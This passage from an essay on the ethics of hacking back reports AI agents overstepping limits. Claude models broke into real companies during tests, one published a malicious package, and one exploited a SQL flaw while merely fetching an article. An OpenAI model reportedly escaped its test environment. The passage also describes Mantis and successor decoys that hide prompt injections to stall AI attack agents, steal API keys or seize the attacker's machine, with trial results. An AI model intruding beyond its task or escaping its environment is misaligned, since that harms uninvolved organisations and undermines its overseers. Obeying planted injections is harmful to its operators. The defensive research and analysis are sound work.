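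After the Navy outage, the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver wrote on the Bugtraq security mailing list that it should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. He was right about worms. Testing Welchia on one machine would have revealed very little, because the harm came from the number of copies and because nobody could recall them. The PlugX command, however, did not spread. The server sent it only to machines that contacted the server, the authorities chose which networks to include, and they could have stopped at any moment by switching the server off.

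### BrickerBot

Mirai, a program that appeared in 2016, took over cameras, video recorders and routers that still had their factory passwords and used them to flood websites with traffic. A hacker who called himself Janit0r decided to deprive Mirai of machines. In his farewell statement, *Internet Chemotherapy* (2017), he wrote that he had disabled more than ten million vulnerable devices in thirteen months.

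His program, which the security company Radware named BrickerBot, overwrote a device's memory with random data, and sometimes even a factory reset could not revive it. Silicon UK reports that he told a reporter the program first tried to secure each device, and that bricking, or ruining it for good, was "a 'plan B'" for those it could not secure. He had no authority to do this and did not warn the owners, most of whom just found that their router or camera had died. He claimed that internet providers usually passed the failures off as power spikes or bad updates, and he praised one small Californian provider for telling its customers the truth.

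BrickerBot is the closest of the three to an autonomous defence system. Radware's *BrickerBot only attacks compromised devices* reports that it waited on hijacked devices around the world and attacked only devices that tried to connect to them in the way that Mirai's victims did. It struck back without anybody's approval. A Radware researcher tested this by opening a single harmless connection to one of BrickerBot's machines. Within seconds that machine began attacking a decoy on the researcher's internet line, and it stopped after exactly 90 attempts. Devices infected with the Hajime worm also triggered BrickerBot, so it was destroying machines that Hajime's author seems to have wanted to protect from Mirai.

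Janit0r wrote that hijacked routers gave him "an endless supply of nodes for hacking back". Anyone who struck back at BrickerBot would therefore have hit routers belonging to still more uninvolved people.

Radware's title limits the attacks to compromised devices, which describes what the company saw in the spring of 2017. But Janit0r said that in September he found a way into Hikvision cameras that criminals had not yet discovered, and responded by disabling over a million cameras and recorders within three weeks, most of them made by Hikvision and Dahua. Many of those devices had presumably never attacked anyone, so disabling them fails the timing test as well as the target test.

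He also admits to serious side effects. A few hundred thousand modems of two Indian providers stopped working in July 2017, and a few million mobile phone users in Venezuela lost service in August. He commented "Oops" about some leaked passwords that suggested the cameras they belonged to were in airports.

Nobody has confirmed the figure of ten million, and Radware could not verify an earlier claim of two million. In an interview with Krebs (2018), Allison Nixon of the security company Flashpoint said she had no evidence of mass exploitation and that nobody she knew who ran decoys had seen BrickerBot. Radware's decoys had recorded more than 3,000 of its attempts, so it did exist. BrickerBot would not have attacked a decoy that never contacted other machines, which may be why Nixon's contacts missed it.

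Janit0r cited reports of falling attack traffic as evidence that he had done some good. The best figure came from the network company Akamai, which counted 89 percent fewer very large floods in the first quarter of 2017 than a year earlier. But Mirai had not yet launched its big attacks a year earlier, so removing its machines can hardly explain the whole drop. F5's *BrickerBot* says the security company's own data showed a lull that he might have caused, but that the company could not tell whether he had. Nixon thought BrickerBot could even make matters worse. Mirai often closes the access point it used to infect a device, and BrickerBot often only restarted the device, which reopened that access point.

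BrickerBot fails most clearly on gentleness, because Janit0r destroyed devices even though he knew of milder methods and had used some of them. In his statement, he says that in his first big intervention, on Deutsche Telekom's network in November 2016, he only deleted the setting that tells a router how to reach the internet. This took the routers offline without ruining them. He also says that he had been securing providers' routers non-destructively since 2015, and that in 99 percent of cases the providers could have solved the problem by filtering traffic on their own networks.

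### Shooting through the shield

Libertarians have argued about much the same problem using the case of a gunman who hides behind a bystander and aims at someone who can save himself only by firing through the bystander. They agree that the gunman is guilty but disagree about whether his target may kill the innocent bystander.

Rothbard said no. Gordon quotes his rule that the ban on violence against "the persons or property of innocent men" is absolute, whatever the motive. It applies even to Robin Hood, a starving man, and someone defending himself against a third person. Rothbard applied the rule to human shields in a 1984 reply to the philosopher Eric Mack, reprinted in part in Block (2019), *Human shields, missiles, negative homesteading and libertarianism*. He thought it obvious that the shield may shoot the target in self-defence, because the shield is not harming anybody. The target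 who fires at the shield must therefore be the aggressor, and "shooting the innocent shield is murder".

On Rothbard's reading, Mack would have to let the target and the shield each shoot the other. Rothbard thought this gave up the point of natural rights, which is that they are compossible, meaning that everyone can exercise them at the same time without conflict. If two people's rights seem to clash, one of them has no such right, and the philosopher has to work out which. He then imagined a sniper hiding in a crowd of hundreds, whose target could stop him only by throwing a bomb into it. Hardly anyone would defend throwing the bomb, and Rothbard saw no difference in principle between the crowd and the single shield.

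Block reaches the opposite conclusion through an idea he calls negative homesteading. In ordinary homesteading, the first person to work a piece of unowned land becomes its owner. In *The Human Body Shield*, Block (2011) argues that the first victim of a misfortune likewise owns it and may not pass it to anyone else without permission. Suppose lightning strikes a man holding a rod that can pass the current to a stranger. If he uses the rod, he lives and the stranger dies. Block says he must not use it, even if the stranger would suffer only a bad sunburn.

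In the shooting case, the gunman seized the shield before he went after the target, so the shield is his first victim. In Block's view, if the shield could insist that the target not shoot, the shield would be passing his misfortune on to the target, who would die. So the target may shoot. Block says the same about a man whom a monster throws at another person. The person about to be hit may shoot the thrown man, who may not shoot back.

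Nozick had raised both kinds of case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He called the first an innocent threat. His example is a man whom someone throws down a well, and who will crush the person at the bottom without having chosen to. The second is an innocent shield, such as a person whom an aggressor ties to the front of his tank, who will not hurt anybody but is in the line of fire. Nozick asked whether one may kill either of them, and whether they may then fight back, so that innocent people fight each other in self-defence. He left these questions open, but added, in a sentence that Block quotes, that a view which makes non-aggression central "must resolve them explicitly at some point".

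Block's lightning example arguably supports Rothbard. The man with the rod does wrong because he saves himself by diverting the lightning to kill someone it would not have hit. The target who fires through the shield does the same, since nobody was trying to kill the shield until then. Block considers this objection, that the shield is only a prisoner while the target faces murder, and replies that the difference is irrelevant because the target would still die if he spared the shield. The target would die, but that does not explain why having been seized first should count against the shield.

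### A hijacked computer as shield or missile

A relay machine can resemble either of Nozick's cases. A clinic's computer is like the shield when an intruder sends his commands through it to hide, and more like the man falling down the well when the intruder makes it send out a flood of junk traffic.

The comparison with the shield is misleading in one respect. In Block's example, the only reason to fire is that the bullet will pass through the bystander and kill the gunman. Wiping the clinic's computer does nothing to the intruder, who is somewhere else and can switch to another relay.

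Rothbard's rule protects the clinic in both cases, and it protects property as well as lives. The defender may refuse the clinic's traffic, because the clinic has no right to send it, but the defender must not damage the clinic's computer, even to save itself. This is hard on a defender that has no other way to protect itself, and Rothbard accepts that.

Block's argument allows the defender more force, but only when, as in his examples, somebody has to die, the villain is beyond anyone's reach, and the target cannot get out of the way. In the lightning case, he expressly rules out "the possibility that D [the man with the rod] can simply ground the electricity". A network defender can usually do the equivalent by dropping the hostile packets at its own boundary, so that neither it nor the clinic has to suffer the attack. Even when a flood is too large for the defender's equipment, its internet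 provider may be able to discard the traffic upstream.

A case closer to Block's would be one where a flood of traffic from hijacked cameras cuts a hospital off from the records it needs to treat patients safely, and no provider will filter the traffic. Block would presumably let the hospital act against the cameras. His gentleness principle would still forbid the hospital from ruining them if switching them off would work.

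His reasoning would also make the answer depend on who became a victim first. Most of the cameras' owners lose their protection because the attacker hijacked their cameras before he attacked the hospital. But suppose he hijacks another thousand cameras an hour into the attack. The hospital became a victim before the owners of those cameras did, so it may not pass any of its misfortune on to them, not even a harm as minor as a sunburn. To follow this rule, the hospital's software would have to know when the attacker took over each camera, which it cannot learn from the traffic. Even if it could, it is hard to believe that a difference of an hour should decide whose camera the hospital may disable.

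The numbers in a typical attack are also a problem for Block. He objects that Rothbard's example of a sniper in a crowd prejudices the reader by setting hundreds of bystanders against one target. He answers with a case of thousands of targets and one shield, and concludes that a fair test needs equal numbers on both sides. But a flood of traffic from hijacked devices typically has one target and thousands of innocent owners, the same kind of ratio that Block sets aside in Rothbard's example.

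Applied to a hijacked computer that is attacking a company, the two views come out as follows.

| Response | Rothbard | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse its traffic | Allowed | Allowed |
| Make the malware on it delete itself | Forbidden unless the owner consents | Allowed if refusing traffic fails to stop a deadly attack and the owner was the earlier victim |
| Switch it off for a time | Forbidden unless the owner consents | Allowed on the same conditions, if deleting the malware would not work |
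| Wipe it | Forbidden unless the owner consents | Allowed on the same conditions, if nothing gentler would work |

Block's column assumes a threat to life because all his examples involve one. He might well extend his position to threats against property, given how far he lets a baker go to save his bread. Even then, the defender would first have to refuse the traffic, which would be enough to stop most attacks. The two philosophers would therefore rarely give a network defender different instructions, though they disagree sharply about shooting.

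### The owner who did not patch

So far the owner has counted as innocent, but Janit0r disagreed. In *Internet Chemotherapy* he called for lawsuits to have insecure devices treated as an "attractive nuisance". The attractive nuisance doctrine can make landowners liable when something dangerous on their land, such as an unfenced swimming pool, attracts and injures children. He argued that if a homeowner can be liable to an injured burglar, a device's owner, maker or internet provider should be liable for the damage attackers do through it.

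The analogy is loose, because the doctrine protects the child who wanders in, whereas an insecure camera harms somebody else, and only after a criminal chooses to misuse it. There may still be a good case for making careless owners pay damages, but it would have to be argued in court with the owner present, and it wouldn't entitle anyone to disable the camera.

Failing to install a patch does not make anyone an initiator of force, because Rothbard required an overt act. A man who leaves the keys in his car is careless, but if a thief drives the car into a shop window, the thief attacked the shop. The owner of an unpatched computer is in the same position. He has done nothing to the defender and often does not know the defender exists.

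Often the owner has not been careless. When Welchia arrived, the Navy was still testing a patch that Microsoft had released a month earlier, and was about to install it that week. A Navy officer told Route Fifty that they had been "erring on the side of caution", because a patch can break other software. Some owners cannot secure their devices. BrickerBot got into many of them with passwords that the manufacturer had built in, according to ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017), an alert from the US government's team for industrial control systems. Industrial systems also often contain internet-connected devices that their owners don't know about, according to the alert.

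Janit0r's timeline includes a clearer example. In January 2017 the supplier of modems to Rogers, a Canadian internet provider, sent an update that accidentally let anyone on the internet take control of them. Mirai quickly found the modems, and a large number ended up bricked, although the customers had done nothing except receive an official update.

His case was stronger when he blamed the manufacturers. Gizmodo's *This Hacker Is My New Hero* quotes him as saying that if a car or power tool had a safety feature that failed nine times out of ten, the authorities would take it off the market. But the people who had bought the devices bore the losses from BrickerBot. F5 points out that they might replace a dead camera with another that is just as insecure, giving the same careless manufacturer, or one like it, another sale.

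An owner is harder to call innocent once he knows that his machines are being used in an attack. Suppose a provider has twice warned a company that its cameras are flooding a hospital's network with traffic, and the company leaves them running because it does not want to pay for a technician. One could fairly say that the company has joined in the attack, like a man who watches his dog bite a neighbour and will not call it off. The neighbour may drag the dog away and shut the gate, but he may not burn down the kennel, because the tests of gentleness and proportion apply to guilty people too. An autonomous defender would also need evidence that the owner received the warning and ignored it, which attack traffic and IP addresses do not provide.

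### Help that nobody asked for

Deleting malware from a stranger's computer is an unusual kind of force because nearly everyone would welcome it. The owner loses a program that was spying on him, but he keeps his files and the machine works as before. One could argue that the FBI did the owners of those 4,258 computers and networks a favour, and that a rule against aggression should not forbid this.

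Read literally, American law would make a private company that deleted PlugX without authorisation guilty of the same offence for which the FBI was investigating the hackers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, quoted in the FBI's affidavit, defines damage as any "impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program or a system, and PlugX is a program. The FBI solved this problem by getting a warrant, but that would not have satisfied Rothbard, who wanted no state at all. In his theory, permission to enter someone's property has to come from the owner, so a judge in Pennsylvania could not give the FBI permission to enter other people's computers.

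The PlugX operation only replied to infected computers that contacted the server, which made it much safer than searching for machines to break into. But that contact did not amount to the owners' consent, because the malware initiated it and could not give permission on their behalf. BrickerBot also waited for other machines to make contact, at least in the attacks Radware studied, and their owners clearly had not agreed to what followed.

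Presumed consent is a better argument. Long lets a rescuer act without permission when the person would surely agree and there is no time to ask. The PlugX operation meets the first condition for almost every owner but does less well on the second. Sekoia held the server's address for ten months before the first commands went out, and the hackers could not give orders through it during that time. The FBI sent its notices through internet providers after the deletion, and it could have used the same route beforehand to tell owners what it planned and let them refuse.

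The case for acting first is that few people answer letters of that kind, and the worm was still spreading on USB sticks while everyone waited. The company also would not control the address forever, and somebody else might later have bought it. These are good reasons not to require a reply from each owner, but they do not justify giving owners no chance to object. A dissident group might have wanted to preserve the traces on its computers to find out what the hackers had taken, and the self-delete command removed the folder where PlugX kept its files. A researcher might have been keeping an infected machine on purpose. A few weeks' notice would have protected both with little harm to anybody else.

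Nobody can plausibly presume consent to Welchia. Its author may have thought that any owner would want the patch, but the Navy already had it and had decided to test it first. Welchia overrode that decision on tens of thousands of computers. BrickerBot's author, Janit0r, called his project chemotherapy and admitted that it was harsh. But doctors give chemotherapy to try to save patients who have agreed to it, whereas Janit0r asked nobody and ruined each device for the benefit of other people.

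An autonomous defender could rely on presumed consent only if someone had established beforehand that its command would not harm the owner. The FBI could do this because it was dealing with a single version of PlugX and could repeatedly test that version's self-delete command on its own computers. An AI agent that writes a new cleaning program during an attack has not tested it on the kind of machine it is about to enter, and may not have identified what kind that is. It can still block the traffic and report the address to the provider, which knows who the customer is and can ask for permission.

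## Mantis: decoys that counterattack AI intruders

An AI agent that attacks a server has to read each reply before choosing its next step, and the server's owner controls the replies. By putting the right text into one, the owner may be able to make the agent waste time or work against its own operator. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, used this idea to build Mantis, the first worked-out system for automatically hacking back at AI attackers. Mantis doesn't have to trace anyone, because the attacker's own agent carries out the counterattack.

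### How Mantis works

Mantis runs alongside a server's real services and adds decoys that look easy to break into. One is a file server that accepts the user name "anonymous". Another is a login page with an SQL injection flaw, which lets a visitor log in without a password by typing database commands into the form. Both weaknesses are common in the public hacking exercises that language models have learned from, so agents tend to try them early.

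When an agent exploits a decoy, a component called the injection manager writes a prompt injection, which the decoy includes in its next reply. Formatting codes hide the injection from a person looking at a screen, but the agent sees it because it reads the raw reply. Pasquini and colleagues waited for an exploit because they wanted to confirm that the visitor was hostile and had noticed that agents were easier to steer once an attack seemed to be going well. Injections that appeared to help with the attack also worked better than a blunt order to ignore all earlier instructions.

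The defender chooses one of two goals in advance, the milder of which is to stall the agent. The injection sends the agent into a fake file system that creates new folders whenever it opens one, so the search never ends. None of the tested agents turned back. The defender can also have the file system list thousands of folders at a time, which raises the attacker's costs because AI companies charge by the amount of text a model reads.

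The other goal is to take control of the machine the agent works from. The injection gets the agent to open a connection that lets the defender run commands on that machine. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a person could then take over from Mantis, or that Mantis could pass the connection to an automated system that seizes the machine or gathers intelligence. They also mention using the machine to get into the rest of the attacker's network.

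### The 2024 trials

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three publicly available attack agents, which ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice machines that the training site Hack The Box rates as very easy. The researchers chose easy machines because the failure of an agent that would have failed anyway is little evidence that the defence works. Each agent had 30 rounds to find a secret on the machine, and they ran every set-up ten times. They counted a run as a success for Mantis only if the agent both missed the secret and fell for the trick.

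Without Mantis, the agents found the secret in 134 of 150 runs. With Mantis, they found it in less than 3 percent of runs, and Mantis achieved its goal in about 95 percent. The file server was a better decoy than the login page. With the file server, Mantis took control of the agent's machine in 148 of 150 runs and stalled the agent in 143 of 150. With the login page, it took control in about 90 percent of runs, because some agents made mistakes in the exploit and moved on to the real service.

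The researchers ran these tests on isolated virtual machines, with models that are now two years old and agents that nobody had warned about decoys. They compared Mantis only with no defence, and didn't test what would have happened if the decoy had reported the intruder and the server had stopped responding to it.

### What came after Mantis

Planted traps continued to do well at first. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) reported that its traps protected all 11 practice machines. A year later, the same approach failed against newer models. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 tricks, including prompt injections, planted around 15 web applications with known flaws. Four models each attacked every application three times. They broke in for 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application, both with no defence and with all 13 tricks in place. The agents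 mostly ignored lures unrelated to what they were trying at the time, or dropped them after a check or two.

AgentSnare, the researchers' own system, builds its decoy while the agent explores it. If the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent has already seen. A separate program keeps a record of everything in the fake computer, so a password found in one place still works in another. No model broke into any of the 60 real targets. The agents spent half their actions on the decoy, and 648 of their 724 claims of success were based on fake evidence. But they could still reach the real application throughout, so the protection lasts only as long as the agent keeps choosing the decoy.

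In November, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) removed that weakness in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code and plans fake pages and passwords. A simple program then watches each visitor. If a visitor uses a planted password, opens a fake page or sends attack code to a part of the site that the plan marks as risky, the program sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the site, where a break-in doesn't reach anything real.

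Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 real applications without the defence and 5 with it. Roh and colleagues then tried ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions that summer. It compromised 20 of the 40 applications without the defence and none with it, although nine of the defended applications produced no valid run. On 20 new applications, the count fell from 15 to none. In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX's exploit worked only on the copy.

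Two other successors to Mantis do target the attacker's own systems. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) built a decoy that adapts its replies and eventually asks the attacking agent for its API key, the secret code that lets a program use an AI model on its owner's account. They tested it on eight attack agents, each with two models and three runs per model. Attacks on the real target succeeded in 46 of 48 runs without a defence and in 38 with AgentTrap. The decoy got the key in nine runs, all with the same two agents.

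The second is BlackSea, a defensive decoy system released by Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, studies how the owner of a target can attack the tools attacking it. They examined 12 attack tools and seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For 10 of the 12 tools, they found a way to take over the operator's own computer, usually by escaping from the sealed environment in which the agent ran. They did this by deceiving the agent about what it was handling, without ordinary prompt injections, and based BlackSea on the same techniques. The figure of 10 is the number of vulnerable tools, not a success rate for BlackSea against real attackers.

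Pasquini and Ateniese, who helped create Mantis, have since become more cautious. In *Say Shibboleth*, a November 2026 paper on identifying attacking models, Pasquini and colleagues call BlackSea and Mantis's takeover mode "not generally applicable", because both can count as hacking back.

### Agents that recognise the trap

*Say Shibboleth* also notes that developers increasingly train models, and build the software around them, to resist injected instructions. In the AgentTrap trial, for example, three of the eight agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, which recognised the request for a key as a trick and refused. They still broke into the real target in 16 of those 18 runs.

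An attacker can also teach an agent what decoys look like. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compared two versions of an attack agent that differed only in their prompts. The ordinary version correctly identified 19 percent of the decoys. The other, whose prompt explained the known signs of a decoy, identified 97 percent and mistook the real service for a decoy in only 0.7 percent of cases. Both versions had collected nearly the same evidence, but the ordinary one didn't interpret it as a sign of deception. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) built an agent that skips suspected decoys to save its budget for real machines.

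Cordeiro and colleagues then had their agent attack the decoys it found. It froze one that imitates industrial controllers, though basic checks still showed the decoy's ports as open. It also changed the station name that a decoy fuel tank monitor reported to later visitors. This is a risk for a defender that strikes based on what its decoys report, because an attacker who can falsify those reports may be able to influence whom the defender strikes.

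Deception still works on AI agents to some extent. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human professionals. It concludes that decoys still fool AI attackers, but for different reasons than they fool people. An agent that recognises one trap may also fall into the next. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 defended tasks, and five of those reports correctly identified something else as a decoy. When Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare against the decoy-aware agent from *Rouxii*, the agent broke into none of the 15 applications. This is weak evidence, because the agent had broken into only three without any defence.

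In these results, decoys that keep an intruder busy on the defender's own machines have worked better against newer models than planted injections have. The BlackSea study's findings suggest that taking over the attacker's machine is still possible, but it is likely to work best against people who take few precautions. Pasquini and colleagues warned in 2024 that a savvy attacker could run an agent in a sealed environment. In the AgentTrap trial, six of the nine captured keys came from agents running on the cheaper of two DeepSeek models, and one agent could not have given up its key even if fooled, because its tools ran where they had no access to the key. A professional criminal can copy that arrangement, but a student trying out an attack tool, or someone whose assistant has connected to the wrong server by mistake, probably won't have thought of it.

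### Whose machine the reply reaches

Mantis avoids the main problem with MonsterMind. The injection travels back along the two-way connection that a login requires, so an attacker can't use a forged address to aim it at someone else.

Mantis is also less likely to hit a relay machine than a strike at an IP address would be. If an attacker runs his agent at home and passes its traffic through a clinic's computer, the clinic's computer only forwards the reply. The agent reads the injection and opens the connection from the machine where it runs its commands.

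But that machine may not belong to the attacker either. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an intruder who took over a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and used it to attack others. His working files on the server showed that he was using Claude. If he had run into Mantis while working from there, the counterattack would probably have given Mantis's owner control of the friend's server. By copying the files before cleaning the machine, the friend gave the researchers much better evidence than the counterattack would have, without anyone having to break in.

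Attackers also rent machines. A defender that seizes a rented machine interferes with the hosting company's property as well as the attacker's work, and if the takeover spreads from the attacker's isolated environment to the host computer, it may reach other customers. The hosting company could shut down the attacker's account without taking over the machine or putting other customers at risk.

An attacker might still be able to make Mantis attack someone else, though not by forging an address. Suppose a company's AI assistant visits a web page where the attacker has planted text that persuades it to log in to a decoy. Mantis would detect a real connection and a real login, and would try to take over the assistant's machine. The company would have been attacked twice, first through the web page and then by Mantis.

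### Stalling, taking keys and taking control

The four tests separate the designs fairly clearly.

| Response | Target | Timing | Gentleness | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall the agent in fake folders | Passes; stays on the defender's machines | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless a bystander pays the bill |
| Move the visitor to an isolated copy | Passes; stays on the defender's machines | Passes | Passes | Passes |
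| Trick the agent into giving up its key | Doubtful; the key may be stolen | Passes while the attack continues | Fails if cutting the connection would work | Depends on what the defender does with it |
| Take control of the agent's machine | Doubtful; the machine may be rented or hijacked | Fails once the attack is over | Fails if cutting the connection would work | Doubtful; nothing limits what follows |

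Stalling the agent in endless folders is easy to defend because the agent came to the defender's server and can leave at any time. Libertarians generally treat fraud as a kind of force because a swindler uses a lie to get someone's property. The folders also deceive the agent, but they don't take anything, and an intruder has no right to an honest answer about where the valuable files are.

Running up the attacker's bill on purpose is harder to justify. A defender who makes every reply thousands of lines long is trying to impose an expense as well as keep the agent occupied. That expense may fall on someone else, since an attacker using a stolen API key spends the key owner's money. A defender who wants to stay within the rules can keep the replies short, because the agents in the 2024 trials kept searching anyway.

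AgentTrap's request for a key looks much more like ordinary fraud, because the defender lies to get something valuable. He could argue that the key helps the AI company find the customer behind the attack, and reporting it for that purpose seems harmless. But using the key himself would mean entering someone's account without permission.

The best argument for taking control of the attacker's machine is that it worked slightly better than stalling. In the 2024 trials with the file server as the decoy, agents still got the real secret in 5 of 150 runs when Mantis tried to stall them, and in none of 150 when it tried to take control. Block requires a victim to use gentler means only if they protect him equally well, so on his view those five runs might excuse taking control.

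This argument would be more convincing if stalling were the only alternative. A defender that has caught an intruder in a decoy can also block all further traffic from the intruder, or move it to a copy as Roh and colleagues do. Neither paper compares its system with plain blocking. *Optional Traps* (2026), a study of fake passwords and AI attackers, notes that few researchers compare deception with equally well-secured systems that don't use it. Without such a comparison, a defender can't show that hacking back was necessary.

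The defender also keeps control after it has shut down the agent and stopped the attack, because the connection to the agent's machine remains open. Using that connection to copy files or explore the attacker's network would then be investigation or punishment, and Rothbard and Rand both wanted proof of guilt before any punishment.

As for proportion, opening the connection does little damage in itself. But Pasquini and colleagues point out that the same method can deliver any program, so the defender could just as easily wipe the intruder's machine. The intruder may have done little wrong. It has broken into a fake server that contains nothing, and the defender infers the threat to the real one. That inference is reasonable when an agent has been trying one service after another, but much less so if it touched only the decoy.

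The attacker's agent doesn't give the defender the right to enter by opening the connection, though the defender might argue that this means he never broke in. The Georgian officials could have made a similar argument about their bait file. The agent had no authority to let the defender in, and he knows this, since he had to deceive it. Similarly, a burglar's servant who is tricked into handing over the keys to his master's house has not given anyone the right to go in.

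### What touching a decoy proves

The Mantis paper argues that if someone exploits a decoy, "it is reasonable to assume their malicious intent." *Optional Traps* also repeats the usual view that any contact with a decoy is suspect. Suspicion is enough for an alert, but whether it justifies a counterattack depends on what the visitor did and why.

On the decoy file server, Mantis sends its first injection as soon as a visitor logs in anonymously, before he has opened or copied anything. Anonymous login began as a way of sharing files with the public, so a server that accepts it appears to invite strangers in. Someone cataloguing open file servers would log in the same way. The decoy that worked best in the trials is therefore the one whose trigger gives the weakest evidence of an attack. Its owner could get stronger evidence by waiting until the visitor used a password that he could only have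 stolen.

Exploiting the login page is a much clearer overt act in Rothbard's sense, since nobody types database commands into a password field by accident. But the attacker may have permission. Companies pay testers to break into their systems, and sometimes keep the test secret from their own security staff to make it realistic. The tester commits no aggression because the owner has agreed to the attack. Mantis would counterattack anyway unless someone had registered the tester's machines beforehand. All three agents in the 2024 trials came from research on this kind of testing.

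Researchers visit decoys too, sometimes deliberately. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide study that identified 7,605 decoys with a single packet each. Such a packet wouldn't trigger Mantis, but it shows that contact alone is poor evidence of hostility. AgentTrap's decoy therefore waits for continued, increasingly specific attacks before asking for a key. Such attacks are better evidence of what the agent is trying to do, but not of whether its operator knows about it.

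### Agents that stray

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real organisations by mistake. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The tests were hacking exercises that used an environment run by the evaluator Irregular. Android Authority reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left a live internet connection in place.

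Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Claude got in through weak passwords and services that required no login, and it attacked one company because the company's name matched a fictional one in the test. Android Authority reports that Opus 4.7 reached a production database, while Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals Claude AI model hacked three companies during tests* reports that Claude noticed real company names and a 2026 system clock, but decided they were part of an elaborate simulation. The security company 7AI contrasts this with the OpenAI model that had deliberately broken out of its test environment two weeks earlier.

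Mantis's decoys offer the same kinds of weak passwords and open services. If one of these companies had been running Mantis, Claude could easily have triggered it, and Mantis would have aimed its counterattack at a machine used for safety testing, even though nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had meant to attack the company.

The company would still have been entitled to throw Claude out, since neither Long nor Block requires an intruder to have a guilty mind. On Rothbard's strict view, the testers could arguably be said to have initiated force, because their software broke in. The counterattack might then pass the target test if the machine it hit was theirs. It would still not be gentle enough, since the company could end the intrusion by closing the connection.

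Unlike a spring gun, it could also start by telling the intruder to leave. Instead of an injection, its reply could contain a plain statement that the system is real, that the agent has no permission to be there and that it should stop and inform its operator. Claude might have dismissed this as part of the simulation, as it did the other signs, and an agent trained to distrust text from strangers might ignore it. But the defender loses nothing by sending the message, and can still disconnect the agent if it carries on.

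Some AI agents break into websites while carrying out ordinary requests. For *LLM Safety Tests*, the security company Truffle Security built 30 mock corporate websites and gave AI agents tasks such as finding an article, without asking them to hack anything. The article was reachable only through a SQL injection flaw, the same weakness as in Mantis's login page. Contra's *Protect Your Website*, a user's post about the experiment, reports that Claude Opus exploited the flaw 70 percent of the time across 1,800 runs.

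The person who asked for the article is like someone whose courier climbs through a window to collect a document. The company may put the courier out and ask the sender to pay for the window, but it may not search the sender's house, because he didn't break in and may not know that anyone did. As these experiments become better known, users and AI companies will find it harder to say that they couldn't have foreseen the damage. That strengthens the case for making them pay for it, but a decoy still can't distinguish a user who wanted an article from one who wanted the customer database.

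For this reason, the best response to a decoy's alarm does little harm if the visitor is innocent. Moving the visitor to a copy of the site nearly meets this standard. In 117 defended runs, Roh and colleagues also sent an automated visitor to follow ordinary links, and their program never classified it as an attacker. They admit that this doesn't represent real customers, who log in, search and upload files. A customer whom the program misjudged would remain on the fake site and might place orders that nobody would receive, so Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep a way to let people out.

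## The US memorandum of August 2026: licensed private strikes

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that lets private companies break into computers abroad on the US government's behalf, provided that officials have approved the operation in writing. The targets are foreign criminal groups, which may never have attacked the companies. Unlike MonsterMind and Mantis, the programme leaves the decision to strike with people.

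### From self-defence to letters of marque

American legislators had been trying to license some private hacking since at least 2017, when Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act. Graves reintroduced it in 2019, but Congress passed neither version. The bill would have protected a victim from prosecution for entering an attacker's computer to identify him, interrupt a continuing attack or watch what he was doing. The victim would have had to notify the FBI first, and could not destroy other people's data or break into an intermediary's computer. These limits come closer to the non-aggression principle than anything that followed.

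Later bills dropped the requirement that the hacker be a victim. They would revive letters of marque, the licences Congress once gave private shipowners to capture enemy vessels. *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (Office of Congressman David Schweikert, 2025) describes a bill to "deputize licensed cyber operators" against foreign criminals. The United States has not issued such letters since the War of 1812. The National (2026) reports that other countries might regard the hacking as a breach of their sovereignty. It also reports a comparison between the bill and bug bounties, which companies pay to people who find flaws in their software. A libertarian would reject the comparison, because a company that offers a bounty has consented to the hacking.

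In March 2026 the White House published a cyber strategy. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) reports earlier speculation that the strategy might authorise companies to hack back. The White House did not go that far, but it promised to "unleash" the private sector with incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks".

Senator Mike Lee introduced another letters-of-marque bill, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, in July. Under the bill, the president would name foreign cyber threats in a public registry and license private hackers to seize or disrupt their assets. Licence holders would post a bond, keep a log for five years and compete for bounties, and nobody could sue them for anything their licence expressly authorised. According to *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026), the bill was making no progress by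 the time of the memorandum. The administration avoided Congress by relying on its existing law enforcement powers.

### What companies may do

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts the programme under the National Coordination Center, part of a homeland security task force. Two directors run it, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security. A company joins by signing a contract with either department, after officials check its skills, record and staff, and the security of its premises. The company can then make commercial agreements with other businesses, which pass on information about threats, and with public agencies, which point out criminal groups. It uses this information to propose operations.

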